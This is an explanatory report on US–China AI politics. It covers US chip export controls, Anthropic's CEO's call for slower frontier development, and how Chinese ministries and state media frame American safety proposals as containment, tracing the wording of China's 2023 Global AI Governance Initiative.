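# Why China calls American AI safety proposals containment, and whether US chip controls are the cause

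## What are the US chip controls, the American proposals on AI risk, and China's complaint?

The United States denies Chinese companies the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Chinese state media, and at times Chinese officials, describe American proposals to make AI safer as attempts to hold China back. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models, and the state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In Chinese official usage, containment (遏制) means a deliberate US policy of stopping China's rise, a more serious charge than calling a proposal unwise or self-interested.

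China's charge of containment connects US chip export controls with American proposals to reduce AI risk. The controls require a licence for, or forbid, selling advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or related services to China. The proposals are a loose collection, ranging from slower development and model testing to channels for reporting AI incidents and a rule that humans keep control of nuclear weapons. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most capable systems but also restricts the hardware for building them. One answer, which can be called the containment reading, is that the safety talk is itself a tool for preserving an American lead.

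### Why advanced chips matter

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes a huge amount of multiplication, most of which can run side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip the American company Nvidia sells, do this far faster than ordinary processors. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, link many thousands of GPUs and run them for weeks or months. The speed of these links matters too, because a chip sits idle while it waits for another chip's results. After training, the model uses chips again for every answer it gives. This processing power is usually called compute.

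A company with worse chips can still train a good model. It can buy more of them, pay for more electricity, wait longer, or find methods that need less arithmetic. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. So the controls work mostly by making it slower and more expensive to catch up, though how much is disputed.

In a May 2026 paper on US–Chinese competition, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, named advanced chips and the tools for making them as the biggest controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, so its claims deserve somewhat less weight here than a neutral engineer's. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an article in China Daily, a state newspaper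 for foreign readers, instead emphasizes that governments can restrict hardware but that openly shared algorithms are much harder to stop.

Chips also appeal to regulators because, unlike ideas in research papers, they are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that a government can steer AI by governing the hardware. People who worry about AI accidents have promoted the same idea, so the controls and the safety proposals have partly the same origins.

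### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, made these main decisions up to January 2026:

- October 2022: BIS required licences for selling China the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the definition of a restricted chip, to catch versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers.
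- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- January 2026: BIS set terms on which Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best.

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its leading chips, named the results A800 and H800, and kept selling in China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test for links and relied on total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The main threshold is 4,800. In January 2026, the Trump administration made it possible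 to export the H200 to China, though the chip scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold set by the Biden administration.

The diffusion rule was the broadest of the five decisions, but it never took full effect. It covered the weights of the most capable models as well as chips, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

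For H200 sales to China, BIS required that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The paper, a Chinese academic reading of an American rule, calls the new approach "selective, conditional approval", a compromise between wanting to sell and wanting to stay ahead. It also reports Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips on the way or install a backdoor. Few H200s, if any, had reached Chinese firms by late May 2026.

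This record does not fully fit either side's account. A government bent only on stopping China would probably not have licensed the H200. But the restrictions have outlasted a change of party in the White House, and Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor whom the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance cites, argues that three successive US administrations shared the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI.

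### The American reasons

The first US justification for the chip controls was military. In October 2022 BIS said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. The chips that train a chatbot can also run weapons simulations, and American officials argued that they could not reliably separate civilian buyers from military ones because Chinese policy encourages civilian companies and the military to share technology. On this view, a ban had to cover commercial companies to work.

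A second argument for the controls is safety. When the Biden White House issued the diffusion rule, it warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and it wanted the strongest models to stay in places with good security. Supporters also argue that a developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test a system that looks dangerous, while one whose rival is a few weeks behind may feel that it can't. In his essay, Amodei called for slower frontier development and also for measures against China that, as Global Times quoted him, he believed would widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

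But President Donald Trump, not Amodei, runs the controls, and that same weekend he dismissed the calls to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. If Trump doesn't intend to use the US lead to allow more caution, the controls could still provide a margin for safety, but he hasn't adopted that as their purpose.

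The most openly stated reason is the wish to keep a lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Before the talks at the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington could discuss AI with China because it was in the lead. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports both remarks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the heads of Palantir and Scale AI also urged the government to beat China while their companies were winning contracts with the US military.

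This third reason brings the American account closest to the Chinese complaint, because a country trying to maximise its lead has to care how fast its rival advances. In April 2023 Sullivan rejected the Chinese term "technology blockade" (技术封锁), which means foreign restrictions that cut China off from advanced technology. He said the measures covered a narrow slice of technology and a few countries that were challenging the United States militarily. Most trade with China did continue. In its strongest form, the Chinese reply is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so limiting compute slows hospitals, factories and universities along with the army, and calling the slice narrow ignores how much depends on it. Much of the disagreement over the word "containment" is about which description of AI is more accurate.

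### Four kinds of American proposal

American proposals to reduce AI risk differ considerably in who makes them and what China would do under them. Sorting them into four kinds is useful because an objection that fits one kind may be weak against another.

Talks between governments are the least demanding of the American proposals. On 14 May 2024 mid-level American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first dialogue on AI risk, as their presidents had agreed the previous November. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that neither side expected tangible results. At the meeting, the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions, so chip controls were part of the dialogue from the start.

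In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a nonbinding resolution, drafted by the United States, that set out principles for safe and trustworthy AI. According to RSIS, the summits and declarations of that period had also done little to bring governments closer to legal limits on AI.

Appeals by companies and researchers don't have government backing. Among these, Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 drew the loudest Chinese response. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call for a slower pace. Global Times attacked the measures that came with the call, which ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, lists as a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, a crackdown on distillation, and tighter security against the theft of model weights. Appeals don't have to include such measures.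 The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to test whether China would discuss jointly moderating the speed of development.

Technical checks would build a safeguard into the hardware or the model itself. For example, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to verify their location. Its sponsors wanted to catch smuggling, so the check would directly serve the export controls, and Chinese buyers would have reason to dislike it. Like the American testing of H200s, it is not purely a safety measure. Checks of this kind are the hardest to present to Beijing as a shared interest.

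### Who speaks for China, and with what weight

Texts issued in the name of Xi Jinping or the whole Chinese government carry the most weight, because ministries and newspapers have to work within them. The main one on AI is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) is the only Chinese government department that briefs the press every working day, according to SHINE, a Shanghai news site. Reporters can therefore get an official answer to almost anything within a day or so, though it is often short and general. When they asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September 2026, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, and that all parties should develop AI for everyone's good. His remarks, as published in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward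 sound global AI governance* (2026), do not include the word "containment".

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also speaks for the government, within a narrower field. It runs China's export controls, so its threats can cost foreign companies money. On 9 September 2026 it responded to a warning by three US security agencies about Chinese distillation of American models. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of pursuing technological hegemony and a computing power monopoly. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI firms, but also said that China was willing to hold talks. Where the English version has "suppress", the Chinese text reported by 尹 (2026), in *商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断*, has 遏压, a verb that shares its first character with the Chinese word for containment.

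Xinhua is the state news agency, and when it relays a spokesperson's words, they carry the spokesperson's authority. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its own editorials are a strong guide to the leadership's view, but its website also carries other papers' work. For example, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is credited to Global Times, so its appearance on People's Daily Online does not make it a Party verdict on Amodei.

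Global Times is a tabloid that belongs to People's Daily. Its editorials are not policy statements, because no ministry signs them and no official has to act on them or defend them. They also go further than the ministries do. On Sunday 13 September the paper called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and on Monday the MFA chose milder and vaguer words. The editorials still show which accusations the authorities are content to see in print. The state owns the paper, and ABC Color observes that its line on AI follows the one Beijing takes when foreigners criticise its military spending.

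The way Global Times arranges its material can also mislead readers. Its news report on Amodei's essay placed remarks by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) on technological hegemony beside criticism of Amodei, although the ministry had made those remarks three days before the essay was published and about a different matter.

Academics and commentators quoted in state media carry the least official weight but often make the most detailed arguments. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the paper that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Xiang Ligang, a telecom commentator, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The claim in that report that some US officials want to contain China's AI development also came from Xiang, not from a ministry.

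## What does China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative oppose, and is its wording older than the chip controls?

Most of the eleven proposals in Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative concern ethics, privacy, testing and help for developing countries. The complaint about technology restrictions takes up two sentences of the fourth proposal. In the official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China opposes drawing ideological lines or "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain.

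### What the four phrases cover

The Initiative does not define its terms, but eight months earlier China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had given examples in a report about the United States, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023). The report, which China Daily reprinted, has a chapter on technology that can serve as a rough guide to the Initiative's clauses.

On this evidence, drawing an ideological line means sorting countries by political system and deciding on that basis who may buy or build what. One of the ministry's examples is the "clean network", an American campaign to keep Chinese companies out of telecoms systems. The ministry complained that Washington had put "democracy" and "human rights" labels on high technology.

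The same chapter gives the "chips alliance", an American plan to coordinate semiconductor policy with Asian partners, as an example of "small blocs", a term close to the Initiative's "exclusive groups". In AI, an exclusive group could be an agreement among allies to share chips or models, or it could be a safety body. If the United States and its allies set up a network to test dangerous models and kept China out, Chinese officials could call it an exclusive group even if its members cared only about accidents. The English wording gives some protection against this, because China objects there to groups formed "to obstruct" other countries.

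The Initiative opposes using monopolies to create barriers, but not monopolies themselves. In AI, the obvious candidates for such monopolies are the few companies that make the best chips and chipmaking machines. The 2023 report describes how the United States pressed Japan into a semiconductor agreement in the 1980s. By the ministry's figures, Japanese firms' market share then fell from 50 percent to 10 percent, though South Korean competition was a major reason for the decline.

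In United Nations debates, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means economic sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's authority. Beijing applies the term to the chip controls. An American official could object that declining to sell one's own products doesn't coerce anyone. The term also fits less well when other governments adopt similar rules. In the 2023 report, the ministry complained that Washington had lobbied the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chips and related equipment to China. By then, "exclusive groups" might have described the arrangement better.

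The chip controls therefore fall under several of the phrases, most directly the one about supply chains. But that phrase would apply equally to China if, for example, MOFCOM banned the sale of a chipmaking material to one country.

Neither the English nor the Chinese text names a country, probably on purpose. Xi was inviting other governments to support the Initiative, and many of them buy American technology and would not have wanted to endorse an attack on the United States.

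The Chinese text is harsher than the English. It describes exclusive groups as "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development, and uses the same adverb for severing the global AI supply chain. The English omits the word in both places. There is a smaller difference in the second proposal, which opposes manipulating public opinion and interfering in other countries' affairs. The Chinese refers to using an *advantage* (优势) in AI technology to do this, which points towards whoever is ahead, while the English covers any use of AI.

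The missing adverb, "maliciously", matters because containment is an accusation about intent. The American account is roughly that the controls slow Chinese companies as a side effect of keeping chips from the Chinese military, whereas "maliciously" implies that the harm is deliberate. The word could also be read as exempting controls adopted in good faith, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese official using it to excuse the American rules. However, 遏制, the Chinese word for containment, does not appear in the Initiative.

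### Risk testing and human control

The next proposal after the complaint is about safety. China wants AI to be tested and assessed by level of risk, with stricter management for some categories than for others. It wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Elsewhere in the Initiative, China calls for joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, and for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, especially from major countries. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The preamble mentions both the "huge opportunities" and the "unpredictable risks" of AI.

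Some American proposals would fit the Initiative, including model testing and a rule that humans keep control of nuclear weapons. Nothing in the Initiative suggests that testing or human control is a cover for something else. The complaint about access and the requests for safety are in consecutive paragraphs, but no sentence connects them, and the containment reading depends on that connection. A newspaper making this argument can cite the fourth proposal for the complaint but has to make the connection itself.

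The safety passages are also very general. China does not specify who would run the tests or which results should stop a company from releasing a model. It also does not propose slowing development. A slowdown would be hard to reconcile with the fourth proposal's principle that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, because it could preserve the current ranking of countries.

Chinese scholars who explained the Initiative to a domestic audience emphasized risk. Backer's *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) reproduces several of their essays from a state-run social science website. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described preventing risk as the Initiative's main purpose, and divided the risks into ethical and security risks. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations saw its central problem as balancing security and development. She cited China's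 attendance at the British AI summit as a sign of openness, but also warned against a winner-takes-all outcome in which the strong keep getting stronger. Both scholars had good reason to present a text by Xi as constructive, but they could have done so by denouncing the blockade, and they mostly didn't.

### One day after the American rule

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules on 17 October. Because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in October, the two announcements were probably less than a day apart.

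The Initiative came too soon after the new rule to be a reply to it. Its eleven proposals, issued in the head of state's name and covering weapons, privacy, trade and the UN, must have taken several ministries weeks to agree on. The organisers had also fixed the forum's date in advance, because foreign leaders were attending. The rule came out during the Beijing night, so it could have led someone to change a sentence before the speech, but hardly to write the document. Even if the drafters had until 20 October, the date on the ministry's page with the English text, they would have had only three days instead of one.

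China had already sent the UN most of the relevant wording before it launched the initiative. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, dated 25 May 2023, set out what China wanted from the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation then under negotiation. Its section on AI urged states not to draw ideological lines or set up exclusive groups "to maliciously obstruct other countries' technological development". Elsewhere, the paper opposed "technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures" and urged states not to "arbitrarily block the supply chain of global ICT products", meaning information and communications technology.

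The Initiative gathers these three passages into two sentences and makes AI their subject. One word in the Chinese also became harsher between May, when states were not to block supply chains "arbitrarily" (任意), and October, when they were not to block them "maliciously" (恶意). That change could have been made at any time in between. Another small sign of continuity is that the Chinese preamble begins its appeal for cooperation on AI governance with 我们重申, "we reiterate", where the English has "We call on all countries".

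The October Initiative leaves out one passage from China's May paper. In its general principles, that paper had asked states to "refrain from overstretching and abusing the issue of security to contain and suppress" the legitimate development of others, with 遏制 as the Chinese verb for "contain". So China had already used the word in a formal UN paper and tied it to the abuse of security arguments, though the passage was about the digital economy in general. If the new American rule had provoked the Initiative, one would expect the accusation to become stronger.

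### The wording before and after October 2022

The first country-wide chip controls could still have influenced the initiative's wording, since they were introduced in October 2022, a year before Xi spoke. Only documents from before October 2022 can show whether the wording is older than the controls.

Two of the initiative's four main predecessors are older than the chip controls. The *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which Wang Yi, then foreign minister, proposed in September 2020, sets out principles for governments and companies that handle data across borders. The ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from December 2021, covers AI in weapons and warfare. The other two followed the controls. China submitted its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening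 Ethical Governance* (2022) to a Geneva meeting on conventional weapons on 16 November 2022, according to Xinhua (2022). The ministry released the hegemony report on 20 February 2023, according to Geopolitical Economy Report (2023).

| Document | Date | Closest wording to the 2023 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Data security initiative | September 2020, before the controls | None of the four phrases. Nearest: "maintain an open, secure and stable supply chain" |
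| Military AI paper | December 2021, before the controls | "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security"; "man-made barriers" |
| AI ethics paper | November 2022, after the controls | "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development" |
| Hegemony report | February 2023, after the controls | "technological monopoly"; "small blocs"; "unilateral sanctions" |
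| UN submission | May 2023, after the controls | All four phrases |

Of the Initiative's four phrases, only "ideological lines" appears in these papers before the October 2022 controls. "Exclusive groups" appears about six weeks after them, alongside the charge of malice, and the clauses on monopolies and coercive measures come later still. Judged by wording alone, most of the Initiative's complaint is newer than the controls.

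A strict count can mislead because the papers cover different subjects. A paper on military AI has little reason to discuss supply chains, and the data security principles are mainly about spying, backdoors and access to files held abroad. Officials also said things aloud that they left out of formal texts. In *Upholding Multilateralism, Fairness and Justice and Promoting Mutually Beneficial Cooperation* (2020), the speech that launched the data security initiative, Wang accused "a certain country" of making accusations in the name of the "clean" network and of using security as a pretext to prey on successful foreign companies, which he called bullying. The summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), covers his three principles at length but omits the accusation.

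The claim most important to the containment reading, that Washington uses security as an excuse to hold back Chinese technology, appeared in a speech by Chinese foreign minister Wang two years before the October 2022 rules. But American restrictions on Chinese technology are also older than those rules. The hegemony report lists measures that cut Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, off from chips and operating systems, and Wang spoke while Washington was campaigning against the company. His speech shows that the complaint is older than the country-wide chip controls, but it doesn't show that the complaint is older than American pressure on Chinese companies.

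The military paper comes closest to linking the complaint to AI risk. Its last point starts from the "dual-use nature" of AI, meaning that the same technology serves civilians and armies. China then argued, in a single sentence, that countries should strengthen regulation and oppose ideological lines and an overstretched notion of national security. Chinese diplomats were evidently already worried in 2021 that rules meant to control military AI could become barriers to everyone else's AI. China's safety language has been in these documents for as long as its complaint about barriers. The military paper also demands that people be able to suspend weapon systems at any time, and warns against the "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". The ethics paper repeats that warning almost word for word and adds that governments should prepare for worst cases.

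Speeches have tended to be blunter than papers. At a Security Council meeting on 18 July 2023, three months before the Initiative, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, complained that "a certain developed country", almost certainly the United States, built "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, also accused it of maliciously obstructing others' technological development. In the same speech he wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is as strong as anything on control in Xi's text.

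### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The most conciliatory successor is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which a conference and high-level meeting in Shanghai published on 26 July. Its thirteen points don't state opposition to anything. They drop the earlier references to ideological lines, exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures, and keep only a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which any country could accept, including the United States.

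The plan's safety provisions are more practical than those of 2023. It keeps risk testing and tiered management, and adds emergency responses, the sharing of information about threats, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Those platforms would be useful in any real agreement on testing, because a government that has to accept foreign results needs a procedure for it. But the plan drops the Initiative's explicit line about keeping AI under human control and uses the vaguer word "controllability" instead. It also calls for faster construction of computing infrastructure and more help for developing countries to use AI, so it can't have been meant to bring about a general slowdown.

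The plan does not show that Beijing had dropped its grievances. It came out of an international meeting, and deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu thanked all the countries that had contributed to its adoption. A text that several governments have to accept will usually be blander than one country's own position. In his speech that day, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma said that "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" continued to damage the UN-centred order, though he did not name the United States. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed that morning. Ma presented it as open to every country, which would make it an alternative to exclusive groups.

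Ma went further in New York on 25 September 2025, when the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He urged governments to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" and to prevent AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". Neither phrase is in the Initiative, but both resemble older wording in China's 2021 paper on military AI, in which China insisted that countries must never use military AI to pursue hegemony. Ma added that AI governance could not be left to wealthy nations alone.

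Later that year, a Chinese delegation made a similar point at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, arguing in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言* that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI. China's 2023 objection was to a monopoly over technology, and this one also covered writing the rules.

The Chinese government kept using the Initiative after it released the softer Action Plan. Its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) was the text of the 2023 Initiative, submitted for a UN panel in Geneva on 17 November 2025, less than four months after the plan.

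Supply chains returned to China's official language in July 2026, when the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a paper on cyber governance that describes global supply chains as "deliberately severed", again without naming anyone. The word "deliberately" restores some of the intent that the translators left out of the English text in October 2023. On 16 July, the day before that year's AI conference opened in Shanghai, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed drawing ideological lines and "imposing technological blockades", according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). The phrase about ideological lines repeats the wording of 2021 and 2023. "Blockade" is stronger than anything in the Initiative's English text, though the ministry had already used it in the hegemony report. Sputnik is a Russian state agency and the translation is its own, so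 the exact noun is weak evidence. Lin also spoke of coordinating development and security, as Xi's text does.

Another foreign ministry statement is closer to the Initiative. While Beijing and Washington were in contact about a possible summit, spokesperson Mao Ning urged countries not to form exclusive groups or impose ideological restrictions in the development and governance of AI. She called AI a common asset of humanity, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*, a Ukrainian report based on the Turkish agency Anadolu. The report has no mention of blockades, monopolies or coercive measures. Mao may well have chosen milder words because of the possible summit, but UA.News was paraphrasing Anadolu's own paraphrase, so the reporters may have left those terms out.

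## What have China's ministries said when Americans raise AI risk?

Three officials chaired the first US–China government talks on AI risk, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council. Chhabra later joined Anthropic and testified to the Senate about chips on its behalf.

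China's published summary of the meeting lists the other participants. The newsletter Geopolitechs published the Chinese text with a translation. China sent people from its science and industry ministries, its state planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American side came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation could complain about the chip controls to the Commerce Department, which is responsible for them, but it probably hadn't come to bargain over them, because China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, is not on the list.

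### Two readouts of one meeting

Both governments published their accounts the next day. According to China's, the two sides discussed the risks of AI, global governance and 各自关切的其他问题 (other matters of concern to each side). Some English versions use "mutual concern", but the Chinese refers to each side's own concerns, and each side used the opportunity to complain about the other.

At the first AI dialogue between the two countries, the United States complained about how China uses AI. Adrienne Watson, spokesperson for the National Security Council, said that the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). Watson did not say what misuse she meant. Before the meeting, an American official had told reporters that China's use of AI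 undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

China's complaint about American restrictions takes up one sentence of its readout: 中方就美方在人工智能领域对华限制打压表明严正立场. Translated fairly literally, it says that China made clear its stern and just position on American restriction and suppression of China in AI. The readout does not mention the American concern about misuse, and the statements from Watson that Keaten and Chan quote do not mention the Chinese protest.

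The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Watson spoke of building a global consensus on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and keeping communication open as part of "responsibly managing competition". China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which, as Keaten and Chan point out, could sideline the United States.

In its readout, China said just before the protest that it was willing to work with other countries, "including the United States", on a common framework for AI governance. The sentence after the protest says that both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks. China did not say that the restrictions made the American interest in safety insincere, or that it would withhold cooperation until Washington lifted them. So the readout is good evidence that Beijing could object to the chip controls and still accept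 AI risk as a subject for talks. It is weaker evidence that the two sides agreed on much, since almost any government would accept that AI brings opportunities and risks.

English-language reports of the protest translate 严正立场, a stock phrase in Chinese diplomatic protests, in three ways. Geopolitechs and the Associated Press use "stern stance". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the state broadcaster's international arm and carried on the Chinese government's website, uses "solemn position". Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) uses "firm stance". Because all three translate the same stock phrase, the differences in wording don't show how angry the delegation was.

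The translation of 打压 matters more. Geopolitechs and the Associated Press use "pressure", which governments routinely put on each other. The Chinese outlets use "repression" and "suppression", which are closer to the original and imply an effort to keep China down. That is close to containment, but the Chinese word for containment, 遏制, does not appear in the readout.

### MOFCOM on distillation and monopoly

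By 2026 American officials were complaining less about how China used AI and more about how Chinese companies obtained it. In April, after a US accusation about AI laboratories' intellectual property, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told Washington to "stop technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

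The advisory is a borderline case of Americans raising AI risk. The advisory passages in Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) mostly concern companies taking "restricted proprietary functions" and breaking terms of use, which is closer to an accusation of theft than a warning about dangerous systems. It belongs here because Amodei's essay, four days later, tied a crackdown on distillation to a slowdown.

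MOFCOM's reply of 9 September is the longest and harshest of the official statements. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates it in full. The ministry first accused the United States of double standards, saying that distillation is a neutral method companies everywhere use and that American developers had themselves reported distilling Chinese models.

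This doesn't answer the whole accusation. The American agencies had also described how Chinese companies got access, by routing requests through several pathways and sharing bulk subscriptions among teams of developers. The ministry came closest to addressing this when it said that some American companies abuse their market position by writing broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements. Chinese developers who can't buy access legally may well find those terms unfair, but that is a reason to change the terms and doesn't show that the companies followed them.

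The ministry then accused Washington of seeking two kinds of monopoly, one for particular companies and one for the country. It said that by having security agencies issue the advisory, the United States tied the interests of individual firms to national security and used the fight against distillation as a "pretext" for industrial monopoly. The Associated Press shortened this to a "monopoly of the AI industry". The ministry also said Washington wanted to preserve a national monopoly over computing power and data so that "the US alone wins", in the English version in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

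The ministry did not explain how distillation, or copying a model's answers, relates to computing power, and its statement does not mention the export controls. The likely connection is that distillation lets a company with fewer chips catch up, so stopping it would make the chip shortage hurt more. "Monopoly" is an exaggeration, because Chinese companies make AI chips too, though less powerful ones.

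The ministry's suspicion about American motives is easier to defend. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That fits the ministry's claim that the whole exercise was about who is ahead. But his remark alone does not establish why three security agencies published a technical warning.

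As in Geneva, the ministry acknowledged the risks as well as complaining. It said that the industry was at a critical stage, with risks emerging, and that the two countries should manage them through the intergovernmental dialogue their presidents had agreed on. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but it did not threaten to leave the dialogue.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was milder at that day's briefing. She urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, and called for more cooperation between the two countries.

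### Guo Jiakun on "threat narratives"

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the foreign ministry took a question about it two days later. In Xinhua's English report, which most foreign readers saw, Guo criticised "fear-mongering". The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported his Chinese phrase as 散播各种威胁叙事 ("spreading all kinds of threat narratives") in *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. The phrase leaves unclear whether he meant the threat from AI or from China.

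According to *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, a Reuters reporter described the call for a slowdown and the support for it. The reporter also mentioned a claim in the debate that a Chinese lead in AI could endanger American security, and asked for China's position.

Chinese state media reported the exchange in two ways. Xinhua's Chinese report mentions the call for a slowdown, and in its headline Guo objects to "AI threat narratives". The state broadcaster CCTV, as relayed by the financial news site Yicai, left out the slowdown and said the question was about American AI companies calling China's AI development a threat. Guo comes close to dismissing warnings about AI in Xinhua's version, but only defends China against an accusation in CCTV's.

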